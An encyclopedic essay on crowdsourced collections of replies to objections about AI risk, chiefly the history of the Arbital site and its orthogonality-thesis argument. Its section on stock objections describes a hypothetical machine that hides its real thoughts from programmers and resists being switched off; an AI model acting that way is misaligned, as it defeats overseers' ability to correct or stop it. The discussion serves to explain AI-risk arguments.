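# Crowdsourced objection databases and argument contests in AI safety

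## Stock objections, standard replies and who collects them

An objection database is a maintained collection of objections or questions, each paired with a reply. An argument contest pays people for arguments. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, people have used both since about 2015 to collect answers to the doubts people raise when they first hear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The main attempts are Arbital, a website for explanations and debate; Stampy, a volunteer question bank now called AISafety.info; and a 2022 contest in which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, paid for short arguments. All three invited contributions from many people, while the lists that preceded them were each written by one or two.

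### The argument and three objections to it

The disputed claim, here called the AI risk argument, is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One well-known version starts from self-improvement. People may build a machine that surpasses them at designing AI, and that machine could then redesign itself, getting better at the job each time. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes this as a positive feedback loop. Such a machine would probably have goals, and nothing in the process ensures that those goals suit people. Resources and freedom from interference help achieve any goal, which writers on the subject call instrumental convergence. The usual example, which appears in an exchange on the economics website Econlib (2016), is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips and which could use the atoms in people's bodies for that purpose without being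 hostile to them.

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Much of the early writing about the argument came from people around MIRI. Sympathetic readers also find gaps in the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets it out in steps in order to list those gaps. The first step is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Grace gives the reasons people have for thinking so: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example economically; training may produce it unintentionally; and a system that is somewhat goal-directed may become more so.

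Many people who hear the argument immediately answer that whoever owns the hardware can switch the machine off if it misbehaves. A related objection is that we could keep the machine in a "box", cut off from the outside world. A reader commenting on Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007), an early list of objections with answers, proposed combining a box with four goals: don't lie, don't obscure your goals, ask permission before changing a sub-goal, and disclose any significant effect on human life or the environment. The reader thought this would probably rule out unfriendly behaviour, though people who refuse to follow any rules would remain a problem. The standard reply uses instrumental convergence. A machine cannot make paperclips while it is off, so in the Econlib version it conceals its real thoughts from its programmers and gives them no reason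 to switch it off until it is almost certain to win. The strength of this reply depends on the further assumption that the machine can plan and deceive that well.

Another objection is that the danger is too far away to worry about. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site described below), contains what its author calls an ultra-minimal argument for concern, in which reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied that the probability for any single decade should start far below 1% and that only evidence could raise it. In the commenter's view, progress in language models is not such evidence, because these models lack abilities that a general intelligence would need. The two disagree about the starting probability and about what would count as a reason to change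 it, and neither makes an elementary mistake.

The third objection is that a truly intelligent machine would be moral. Some who hold this believe that moral truths exist, and that a mind clever enough to do the harm people fear from AI would also be clever enough to find those truths and act on them. A weaker version claims only that intelligence and good values tend to go together. Most replies use Sotala's premise that whether a mind values something is logically distinct from how intelligent that thing is. People value cars and good books, for example. Sotala was answering pessimists who ask why a superintelligence would care about us at all, and he replied that its programmers could make it care. The premise also counts against the optimists, since the programmers could fail to do so. Some critics of the AI risk argument already reject this objection. In the Econlib exchange, the critic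 immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the remaining premises too full of jargon to judge.

### Why people want one answer to link to

These stock objections recur in nearly the same form, whether experts or beginners raise them. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) collects responses to named critics and tags each one with the points in dispute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had been MIRI's executive director until shortly before he published the list, kept adding to it after 2015, and it now has nineteen replies and a parody. Seven of the nineteen replies are tagged "timelines", for the objection that the risk is far off, and six are tagged "malevolence confusion", for the belief that the worry requires a hostile machine. The critics with a "timelines" tag include the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun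 and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Muehlhauser chose the tags himself, and the word "confusion" presumes that the critic is wrong, but the tags are still decent evidence that the objections recur. LeCun also appears in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote after numerous debates, many of them with LeCun.

The simplest cause of the repetition is that new people keep arriving. The reader with the box and the four goals had heard of the subject only the previous afternoon. In 2001, when Yudkowsky circulated a long text on "Friendly AI" (his term for AI that is safe and beneficial) for open commentary, he asked people to check its indexed FAQ before commenting, because he had already heard quite a few of the questions. Starglider, a pseudonymous member of a Star Wars and Star Trek debating forum, explained in *Mini-FAQ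 on Artificial Intelligence* that similar questions kept coming by private message, three of them after a single thread.

Most of this discussion later took place on two sites. LessWrong is a forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Readers on both sites vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score, called karma, for each text and its author. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, so established members have more influence over what newcomers see first.

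On a forum it is tiresome to write the same reply for the twentieth time, and the twentieth version is seldom the best. A canonical answer, the reply to which a community links by default, solves the first problem and may solve the second. The objection from distance shows what happens without one, because different authors met it with quite different arguments:

- Sotala granted that the objection has some merit, then argued that a culture of caution among researchers takes decades to grow, unless a catastrophe creates it suddenly. He added, quoting Yudkowsky, that techniques such as neural networks mature without anyone being able to see how they reach their decisions, and that a field which has spent decades on them cannot easily start again.
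- MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, compares the costs of two errors. If the dangers are easy to avert, people lose very little by starting early. If averting them is difficult but possible, they lose much by starting late.
- The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from another nonprofit, concedes that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AI expect it to be decades away at least. It then recommends starting now, because nobody can be sure that it will not come this century and the safety problems may themselves take decades.

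Sotala's point about neural networks still holds, since the leading AI systems now run on them. The Future of Life Institute's concession is out of date. By the time of the EA Forum post above, the argument for concern was that nobody could be confident of having even ten years. MIRI's comparison doesn't depend on a date, but it assumes that early work is worth something, which a person who thinks advanced AI is a century away may doubt. Someone who raised the objection therefore got a stronger or weaker answer depending on who replied. A shared page could combine the good parts of these replies, and an editor could remove the concession once it was out of date.

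Linking to a standard reply can end a conversation that should have continued, particularly if the objection only resembles the stock one. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained of something like this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He had long assumed that his doubts came from his own poor grasp of the subject. After many discussions, he concluded that they were not the "layman's misunderstandings" that the institute's supporters had taken them for, and that the institute had published nothing that clearly addressed them. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both posted responses by September, according to an update to the post. The objections therefore got proper answers only after a prominent person had pressed them in a long essay.

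LessWrong members were arguing about the remedy at around the same time. One critic granted that the institute had discussed his objection elsewhere but complained that its FAQ had no category for it. Someone replied by suggesting that he curate a large library of past objections and responses, in effect an objection database. The same person doubted that it could ever be complete, because once the most common objections have prominent answers, newcomers read those answers and form new objections, which then become the most common ones. If that is right, an objection database will always need updating.

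### Three decisions behind every list

Anyone who compiles such a collection has to decide who may contribute, who selects from the submissions, and how to order the entries. People who compiled the older lists also made these choices, though seldom deliberately.

These collections varied in how much they let other people contribute. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the coming singularity that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had described. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week discussion followed on an open mailing list. The subject was the singularity in general, and its dangers came up only incidentally. Nine years later, Sotala alone published fourteen objections and answered them. The *Singularity FAQ* on the institute's website also had a single author, who thanked a few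 people for help with drafts. When the author announced it on LessWrong, a reader objected to what he described as every other sentence and offered to revise some sections himself. *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ* asked LessWrong readers which questions to add, but left the answers to its author and a few others.

*Singularity Objections* (McCabe 2008) is an intermediate case. Thomas McCabe posted it in January 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. The text still has a wiki's "[edit]" links, so other people may have contributed. One entry, on wars or resource shortages delaying the singularity, refers the reader to a comment by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. A full paragraph of the answer on whether extrapolated graphs prove anything matches Sotala's almost word for word. Several other entries have only a "rebuttal synopsis" of a sentence or two, and the quality varies. McCabe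 answers the objection that people always predict big changes within their own lifetimes by saying that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge of biased forecasting. The reply also shows how much the purpose of these lists has changed, since McCabe was defending the singularity as something to pursue.

Selection is easiest to see in the comments under Muehlhauser's list, where he asked readers for replies he had missed. He had already restricted himself, "somewhat-arbitrarily" in his words, to criticism published after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in September 2014. One reader suggested an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on why it makes sense to begin safety work now. Muehlhauser declined it because it answered a general type of objection rather than a specific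 critic. Another suggested Alexander's reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Muehlhauser left that out as not specific enough to AI, and said he didn't really agree with it either. A third reader asked whether anyone had answered a Vox article that gave five reasons not to worry. Muehlhauser knew of no answer, so the article stayed off the list, which did not include unanswered objections. These choices are all defensible for a list on his own website, but a visitor who sees only the finished list cannot tell whether a missing objection was weak, unanswered, or answered in a way the editor disliked.

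People also disagree about which objections belong on a list. In 2015 a LessWrong member posted nine myths about AI risk, with corrections, and then added two more. A hostile commenter went through all eleven. He called five of them straw men, accepted one as accurate, and protested that nobody had answered a paper of his that attacked the reasoning behind two others. Another sceptic found that the list missed nearly all of his own objections, and planned to write them up so that he too would have something to link to whenever the issue came up. Part of the disagreement is over how to select objections. An editor who picks the ones people raise most often will include Terminator robots, while one who picks the strongest will include published papers that most newcomers have never heard of. It is reasonable to favour common objections in a list for beginners, as long as nobody then cites the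 list as proof that the critics have no better ones.

Sotala simply numbered his entries, and McCabe grouped his by theme. In the magazine GOOD, a writer from the Singularity Institute sorted criticisms into those that doubt the singularity is feasible and those that doubt it is desirable. The much later *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* has five top-level groups, with invented names such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists". Muehlhauser ordered his list of replies by critic, which suits a reader who wants to know how somebody answered Andrew Ng but is less useful to one who has an objection in mind and no famous critic to look up. In February 2016 a commenter asked him to index the replies by argument instead. He had tags he could have used for this, but the list is still ordered by critic. On a site with many contributors, readers' votes could decide how to order the entries without waiting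 for the owner, provided that the voters want the same thing as the people who come looking for an answer.

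## Arbital, 2015–2017: a site for explanations and debate that lacked writers

Arbital was meant to be a website where people would write explanations, argue about them in one place, and vote on what other readers should see first. Yudkowsky proposed it around the summer of 2014 to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who looked into earlier software for organising knowledge, found "a huge graveyard" of failed projects and turned him down. In January 2015 Andreev, unable to find a start-up idea, changed his mind. He thought that, given Yudkowsky's track record, the idea probably had merit, and that at worst he would have built a tool for one person. This account comes from *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), which Andreev wrote from memory. He warns that the dates are fuzzy, though Yudkowsky and the two colleagues who joined later read it before he posted it. The replies to the post include some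 of the best evidence about why the project failed.

### One place for each argument

Yudkowsky wanted to do for arguments what Wikipedia had done for facts. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, he writes that people once had huge disputes over the population of Melbourne and now they look it up. On Arbital, an argument would need to happen only once, with all its branches in the same place and some sign of who believes what. *Fixing online discussion*, a page that Andreev last edited in January 2016, gives the example of whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2. People would argue about it once, and anyone who asked later would find the answer and the reasoning. The subject the team most wanted to explain was AI safety.

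Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. It took Andreev until the summer of 2015 to grasp the whole plan, which had five parts. The team would tackle them roughly in this order, with some overlap:

- Explanations: each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a sequence for each reader.
- Debate: people would blog on the site and comment on both blog posts and wiki pages, with the discussion of a topic kept in one place.
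- Notifications: readers would hear about new comments in threads they followed, and writers about edits that somebody had proposed to their pages.
- Rating: the site would work out which pages and comments were good, even when people tried to make their own look better than they were. Andreev thought a good solution could also replace review sites such as Yelp.
- Karma: users would have scores too, which would affect what they could do. The team still had to decide how much a high score in mathematics should count in, say, art.

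Each part made up for a weakness in another. In a draft announcement from late 2016, Arbital's team wrote that without explanations, a newcomer can catch up on a debate only by reading all of it, piecing it together along the way, or asking someone for a summary. A site with explanations but no debate would hold only what people had already settled. Open debate also attracts bad contributions, which ratings and karma were meant to address. *Fixing online discussion* criticises StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because everyone's vote counts the same there and the people with the lowest standards cast most of the votes. Arbital would give experts more influence within their own field.

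Arbital depended on volunteers but at first kept most of them out, because the plan left karma until last and Yudkowsky did not want to admit a crowd without it. At the time of *Solving online explanations*, the site still lacked karma thresholds and other ways to manage large numbers of people, so only selected invitees could comment or edit. The plan was also very large. Late in 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document about what Arbital was and why the world needed it. Andreev later guessed that the team had built about 15% of what it described, and that a specification of that 15% alone would run to around 200 pages.

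### Pages that fit the reader

Arbital's *Learning from Wikipedia* argues that an encyclopedia handles basic information well and complex concepts badly, and that Wikipedia's remedy, an extra page with a title like "Introduction to general relativity", does not scale. Arbital instead used requisites to suit readers with different backgrounds. Each page lists the concepts it assumes and the concepts it teaches. In the example from Andreev's *Arbital features* (2015), the page on integrals requires the page on derivatives. A reader who has understood derivatives can say so at the bottom of that page, and the site records it. When that reader wants to learn a harder concept, the software can trace what the concept requires, leave out what the reader already knows, and put the remaining pages in order.

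A page could also have lenses, alternative versions of the same explanation shown as tabs. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, while a lens used tangents and many pictures. Hovering over a link showed a summary of the linked page, so a reader who had forgotten a term did not have to leave the current page.

These features would suit the AI risk argument, whose audience ranges from machine-learning researchers to newcomers. But each lens on a page is another text to write, and the writer of a page that can appear in many sequences doesn't know what the reader has just read. Andreev found modular explanations very hard to write, and even harder when they had to form a coherent sequence. He thinks the team spent far too long on requisites. It kept adjusting the software until about 30 pages fitted together in just the right way, when writing more pages would have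 settled many of its internal disagreements.

To show what the site could do, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Lots of people read and loved it. One commenter on the postmortem had given up on understanding the rule, then learned it from the guide with a daughter. The team could not tell whether the format had contributed to the guide's success, since Yudkowsky was already good at explaining things. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a similar guide to logarithms. The team hoped that a steady supply of such guides would slowly bring in readers, but few people could write at that level, and fewer had time to do it for free.

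Another feature came close to what an objection database needs. While a reader typed a question, Arbital showed similar existing questions. If none matched, the new question got its own page, and the site notified subscribers to the original page so they could answer. Someone about to rephrase a common objection could therefore have found the existing answer first. Andreev built this in 2015, when the site had practically no users. Nobody asked any questions, so he couldn't test the feature, and maintaining it felt pointless.

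Arbital also had readers vote on agreement separately from quality, whereas a single upvote mixes the two. A "like" meant that a page did its job well, and it raised the page in search results and gave its author karma. *Arbital features* says a long post that cites various studies and offers a testable alternative to man-made global warming deserves a like even from readers who think it is wrong. Separating quality from agreement matters for ranking objections, because a good objection would otherwise lose points on a site where most readers accept the AI risk argument.

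### Why the team turned to mathematics

At the end of 2015, the team opened a private beta for MIRI. Andreev had hoped that people other than Yudkowsky would finally use the site, but MIRI's staff started using it only many months later, and slowly. He now thinks he should have looked for users at that point, for instance by moving an existing forum for technical AI safety research onto Arbital.

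The team looked for a different subject. It reasoned that a site only about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not come into general use, that outsiders would not widely accept its content, and that it certainly could not become the next Wikipedia. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the main subject became intuitive explanations of mathematics.

This worry had some merit. A standard reply is less persuasive to a sceptic when the other side's best-known advocate wrote it and all the other replies. But the decision also took the team away from the subject on which it had a willing author and a community that kept facing the same questions. By 2018 Andreev no longer believed the premise, because AI safety and MIRI's research had become more respectable. If he returned to this kind of work, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who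 wanted to write about AI.

Yudkowsky meanwhile kept writing about AI alignment on Arbital, in pages that moved to LessWrong in 2025. Few people saw them at the time. One commenter on the postmortem searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside the little-read LessWrong wiki. Another had linked to one of the pages in a post, but had found them only by accident. A third thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing the best essays on Facebook once a month, and guessed he was holding back until the site was finished.

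Nearly everyone who heard the idea for the mathematics project liked it. The team held a writing party and, with Eric Bruylant's help, built a small community in a chat channel. At its peak, about a dozen regulars each wrote a few pages a week for themselves and their friends. Andreev recalled that the site had 50 to 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from an older guide to Bayes' theorem by Yudkowsky. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. The move to mathematics had therefore not made Arbital much less dependent on him.

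The team's dependence on Yudkowsky had become a practical problem. He decided which features to build and how they should work, and he often overruled the others, though always for a decent reason. They could not predict what he would want next, and he was not in the office every day, so work kept stopping until he was available. He was also the only serious user, so nobody else could tell whether a feature helped. Andreev used to joke that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. That summer the three employees decided to run the product themselves and ask Yudkowsky for advice on specific points.

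### Claim pages and the turn to debate

After about a month of deliberation, the Arbital team gave up on mathematics and moved on to debate. The timing seemed good because Anna Salamon, who advised Arbital, had recently argued on LessWrong that the forum's decline had left its community without a common place to talk. The draft announcement anticipated that LessWrong would one day become an archive and Arbital its official replacement. A commenter on the draft advised that presenting the mathematics phase "as not-a-failure is pretty important PR-wise". In the published version, Arbital said that replacing LessWrong was not an explicit goal and described the wiki and explanation features as a foundation that already worked.

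The new design used claim pages, each stating one proposition. Readers record either a probability or a degree of agreement, depending on the kind of proposition. They give a probability for "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", but agree or disagree with "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin" because it is a recommendation. Everyone can see the distribution of votes and who cast them. A blogger could make claim pages for the main points of a post and embed them in it. For example, the Arbital page for a blog post called *Mic-Ra-finance and the illusion of control* lists three claims that the post discusses. Another author writing about the same proposition could reuse its page, so that votes and comments from both discussions were collected in one place. One such page collected predictions from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and Andreev still counts it among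 his favourites.

Claims let visitors see at a glance which objections a community took seriously, but were less useful to somebody who wanted an answer to an objection. If four-fifths of voters disagree with "we can just switch it off", a newcomer learns that the objection is unpopular but must read the comments to find out why. A commenter on *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev's 2017 status report, had hoped instead for a tree in which an assertion branches into arguments for and against, then rebuttals, then answers to the rebuttals. Andreev replied that the team had ruled this out almost from the start because such trees are hard to read and laborious to build and maintain. He considered claims moderately successful.

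Users soon ran into the problem of vague claims, and one of them posted the claim that claims are more useful when they are fairly well specified. A commenter on that Arbital page complained that many existing claims needed discussion just to establish what they meant, and wanted a way to split a claim into its definitions and its supporting arguments. Another agreed that precision is good but admitted that their favourite claim so far, "Effective Altruism's current message discourages creativity", was not precise at all. A probability is hard to interpret if the voters have read the claim differently, but a loose claim may be what gets people talking.

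The site was still only partly open. The team admitted people to its experimental community a few at a time so that it could watch how the discussion grew and correct mistakes early. Others could write pages, but these might not appear in the main feed. Readers who wanted to comment had to click "Propose comment" and wait for the page's owner to approve what they wrote. Andreev conceded that this came from a premature worry about trolls. In the thread under his status report, several people thought the whole site was invitation-only, and one could not believe that a platform nobody had advertised had failed for lack of contributors. Andreev replied that the team had approached many people during the mathematics phase, and that for debate it had asked keen bloggers first. If they were slow to take part, he saw no reason to expect less active writers to contribute more.

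At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that most people in the LessWrong community wanted better debates but would do almost nothing to bring them about. Rogstad and Zolayvar preferred to continue with the existing plan, and eventually left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, a blogging network meant first for mathematicians, who had no good blogging software that could display formulas. He wrote to more than a hundred of them and got a fair number of enthusiastic answers. But from about the summer he could barely make himself work on it, and at the end of the year he gave up. He closed the company and handed the software to MIRI.

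### Why hardly anyone wrote

Andreev thinks people wanted a site like Arbital but didn't want to write for it. When asked about a debate platform, they said they would love one, but he eventually realized that they imagined someone else writing everything while they read and perhaps commented. The same thing had happened with mathematics. He doesn't blame anybody, since he was unwilling to do the writing himself. The pattern held for two subjects and two kinds of contribution, so it is unlikely to be just bad luck. But his explanation goes too far as a claim about people in general. He was pleasantly surprised by how active LessWrong became after its relaunch, and he counts that as some evidence against his view.

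In 2016 the team invited Qiaochu Yuan, among others, to write about mathematics. Yuan remembered making only a few small edits, despite having found writing about mathematics "too easy and addictive" on Math StackExchange, where users answer each other's questions. Yuan's answers there soon get upvotes and often a comment thanking Yuan for the clear explanation. The question also supplies the topic and shows where the person asking is confused.

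Writing an Arbital page seemed to Yuan too much like writing a Wikipedia article, with no thanks, no topic chosen in advance and no particular reader in mind. The modular format made it worse. Someone who wrote only part of a sequence would depend on other people's explanations, which might be unclear or frame the subject badly, and writing the whole sequence would mean remembering every earlier page while imagining what an unknown reader had made of it. Yuan would have felt quite differently if asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

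This seems the most informative comment in the thread, because it comes from the kind of writer Arbital needed and could not get. It also suggests that the team should not have neglected the question system, an unused feature that resembled StackExchange and launched before there was anybody to ask. Objections to the AI risk argument usually come from an identifiable person who wants a reply, so a writer who answers them has the sort of audience Yuan missed.

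Several commenters attributed Arbital's problems to testing demand too late. The team spent years building software for volunteers before it knew whether they existed. One commenter with start-up experience suggested that the team could have asked people to write some explanations before building the product. It could also have put a single guide on a simple hand-made web page, which might take a week, and seen whether readers signed up for more. The commenter was also puzzled that a company said so little about money, which could have paid for content, among other things. Andreev had wanted early feedback in 2015, but Yudkowsky had answered that users don't know what they want until they can use the finished product, and that he could bring them in when it was ready. Andreev now thinks that detailed drawings of the screens would have settled the matter in a month or two.

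The team would have saved time and money by asking people early on to write an actual page, which was the only way to find out how few would do it. Asking people whether they would write, as another commenter recommended, could easily have misled the team. Yuan, when invited, promised to think about it and later recalled feeling some mild pressure to sound enthusiastic. A better test would not have produced any writers, but the team would have learned sooner that it needed another way to attract them.

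Yudkowsky thought the team never built the part of Arbital that would have attracted writers. When a commenter remarked that the site had no good account of incentives, he replied that he had designed a solution from the start and that it "didn't get implemented in time". Elsewhere in the thread, he said that no version of Arbital had reached the stage at which he predicted many users, and that he had said so. Two people asked him to describe the solution, but the thread contains no answer. Another participant wondered why, if the incentives were so important, the plan had put them off until years into the project.

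Yudkowsky's account may be true, but nobody can check it. The team followed his design directly for only a year and a half and built only a small part of it. One commenter concluded that Arbital had never had a fair trial and suggested that somebody try again. Andreev thought this impossible because the exact design existed only in Yudkowsky's head. A former Arbital employee who goes by Habryka agreed that the documents were not enough, and said that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people still proposed things he considered very bad ideas. An incentive scheme that the designer cannot explain to his own programmers is weak evidence that the site would have worked. Karma alone probably could not have done much either, because points are worth more when other people are around to see them.

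### The comparison with Wikipedia

Andreev took Yuan's comment as further proof that collaborative explanations cannot easily work. Someone then asked how Wikipedia could exist, since its articles are also collaborative and their authors also get little personal credit and write for readers they don't know. The commenter added that if Wikipedia had never existed, everyone would have been tempted to conclude from Arbital's experience that the idea was impossible.

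One answer was that Wikipedia may need only a few contributors with unusual motives, and another was that it began when there were fewer other places to write. An early editor remembered wanting to promote video games, when the rules on neutrality and citations were much looser. Others mentioned the urge to correct mistakes on the internet. Andreev added that it is much easier to start or improve a Wikipedia page than to write something educational and readable. This is partly because Wikipedia forbids original research and, as the Computer History Museum describes it, asks contributors to summarise what others have already published. An editor can add one sentence and a citation, whereas Arbital's contributors had to find a new way of explaining something and make it fit with the pages around it.

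The most detailed answer came from a commenter called Jan, the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia and a founding member of Wikimedia's Czech chapter. He said that a dedicated group of volunteers had written most of the encyclopedia, and he called it nonsense that random visitors had. The volunteers had their own hierarchy, procedures for disputes and ways of gaining status. Much of his early work there was translating documents about community norms and setting up such procedures. He thought that altruism brings people in, but that they stay because other dedicated people respond to their edits and improve on them, and because good work brings responsibility and power. Senior editors have considerable power because Wikipedia articles so often appear on the first page of Google's results. He found almost none of this kind of planning in the postmortem. Andreev agreed with the criticism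 overall, but replied that Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community, had written guidelines and run the chat channel part time.

Jan had spent years on a successful wiki, so his account of what keeps editors going deserves some weight. It explains less well how a wiki community gets started. The influence he describes comes from having an enormous number of readers, and the feedback comes from having many other editors. Arbital's dozen regulars enjoyed each other's company, but the site could offer them little influence because it had at most a couple of hundred readers a day, most of them there for Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes.

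## How Arbital's replies to objections were written and later ranked on LessWrong

Arbital had many contributors, but never enough who kept writing. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky was one of the most prolific and wrote roughly a quarter of a million words there, mostly about alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue goals that suit people. Some of those pages answer objections. Sotala had put his objections in a numbered list, but on Arbital each reply has its own page, filed under the idea that the objection attacks. For example, three pages are filed under the one on the orthogonality thesis. The summary of one claims that fetching milk because you want to drink it is not vastly harder than fetching milk because you inherently desire it.

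That summary makes little sense to someone who doesn't already know the objection. The reply also lists four concepts to learn first, including the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, both of which also appear in its list of concepts taught. This suits people who are reading their way through the subject, but a newcomer who is sent the link in the middle of an argument has to learn the listed concepts first.

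### The orthogonality thesis and an objection to it

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final, or terminal, goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible mind pursues, say, paperclips. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or confused. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, so an agent that simply wants paperclips shouldn't either.

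This is the usual answer to people who expect a truly intelligent machine to be moral. The answer needs the strong form, because if minds that want paperclips were always incompetent, nobody would have to fear them.

The objection is to the strong form. The objector argues that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than an agent that wants them only for making paperclips. Real-world competition would remove the weaker agents, so all the competent agents left would value resources for their own sake, and intelligence and goals would not vary freely.

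### The reply, step by step

Yudkowsky's answer, Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, compares a paperclip maximizer with a hoarder. The paperclip maximizer has a utility function U₀, a score that counts the paperclips in the universe. To raise the score, it works out a chain of subgoals, each more detailed than the one before. Yudkowsky describes these six:

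- W₁: get matter under its control.
- W₂: explore the universe to find matter.
- W₃: build interstellar probes.
- W₁₀: gather all the materials for a probe in one place.
- W₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for the cart that carries the titanium.
- W₂₅: move the left controller upward.

The agent must reach every subgoal without spoiling the goals further up. Yudkowsky writes W₁′ for the careless version of the first step, in which the agent gets control of matter whether or not it can still make paperclips from it. W₁ is the part of W₁′ where the expected number of paperclips, E[U₀ | W₁], is high. The objector assumes that the agent would collect matter much more efficiently if it didn't have to protect the higher goals.

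But the hoarder has to meet nearly all the same conditions. Its utility function U₁ scores the resources it acquires and keeps, so it doesn't have to check whether the matter is still usable for paperclips. It still needs probes, materials and rails, and must stop W₂₅ from ruining W₃. Anything that can win a game of Go, build a factory or cross a room without tangling its limbs already coordinates many small steps like this, so one more target at the top of the chain should add little work. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe, which is the same problem for both agents.

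An agent working far down a chain of goals seldom has to think about the goals at the top. It can lay rails without worrying much about what the titanium is for. The exception is a strategy with large side effects, such as building a separate superintelligence that only wants to lay track. An agent considering such a strategy has to check it against its distant goals, but a hoarder would have to do that too.

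Yudkowsky uses chess to show what is wrong with the alternative. A programmer could build a chess program from competing parts, such as one that protects the queen and another that controls the centre, each putting its own goal above everything else, and let them bid for the right to move. Historically, this has not been the most efficient way to play. The best programs search for the move with the highest chance of winning, taking into account any long-range consequences they can detect.

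Finally, he supposes that some goals do take more computing to check. An agent that wants a universe full of flourishing lives might have to make sure none of the computations it runs along the way are sentient. This could take 5% more computing, which the agent would accept. It could save the 5% by building helpers that hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back, so the agent would be worse off than without them. An agent that wants U₀ therefore won't build helpers that want U₁.

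### Testing the reply

This is a good answer to the objection as stated. The objector claimed that hoarders would always be much better, and the comparison reduces their advantage to one check in a long chain. However, Yudkowsky made up the 5% figure for the sake of argument.

The answer works better for a superintelligence than for the weaker systems that come before it. Yudkowsky assumes a planner that notices at least the goal conflicts a human would. He adds that humans are smarter than armadillos largely because they can imagine long-term consequences. But humans also want food, comfort and status for their own sake, and few eat breakfast because they have worked out how it serves their plans. Evolution apparently produced these built-in wants because they take fewer resources than long chains of reasoning. A machine of moderate ability could rely on built-in wants for the same reason.

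Competition is a bigger problem. The objector is asking which agents will remain after they have competed with each other, but Yudkowsky's last step is about what a paperclip maximizer would choose to build. Even a small handicap can matter in that competition. In the comments on the orthogonality page, someone the others call Paul, almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how such a handicap might arise. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its goal. An agent with simple values could put less effort into this and let its character change under competitive pressure.

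Christiano also estimated how much a 5% handicap would matter. In his toy model, two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, with a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. If the two vary independently, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. The handicap shifts the mean of that logarithm by ln 0.95, or about −0.05. This is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic.

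He also warned that the disadvantage grows with time if luck averages out. If each project draws a new productivity in each of a hundred periods and the one with the higher geometric average wins, the handicapped project's chance of winning falls to about 30%. The handicap also matters more when there are more competitors. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore strongest if a single AI quickly gets far ahead of the others, and weakest if many AIs compete for a long time.

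He seems to have known about this gap. The orthogonality page has a heading for selection filters, but the only text under it is a note to write something that distinguishes naive mistakes about instrumental convergence from "more sophisticated concerns in multipolar scenarios", meaning worlds with several powerful AIs. Arbital's long reply therefore covers only the weaker version of the objection.

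The objection does count against the orthogonality thesis, but neither version of it should comfort anyone who doubts the AI risk argument, a point Yudkowsky's reply doesn't mention. If competition favours agents that want resources for their own sake, AIs that care about people lose along with the paperclip maximizers. Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that didn't work.

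### What votes and comments added

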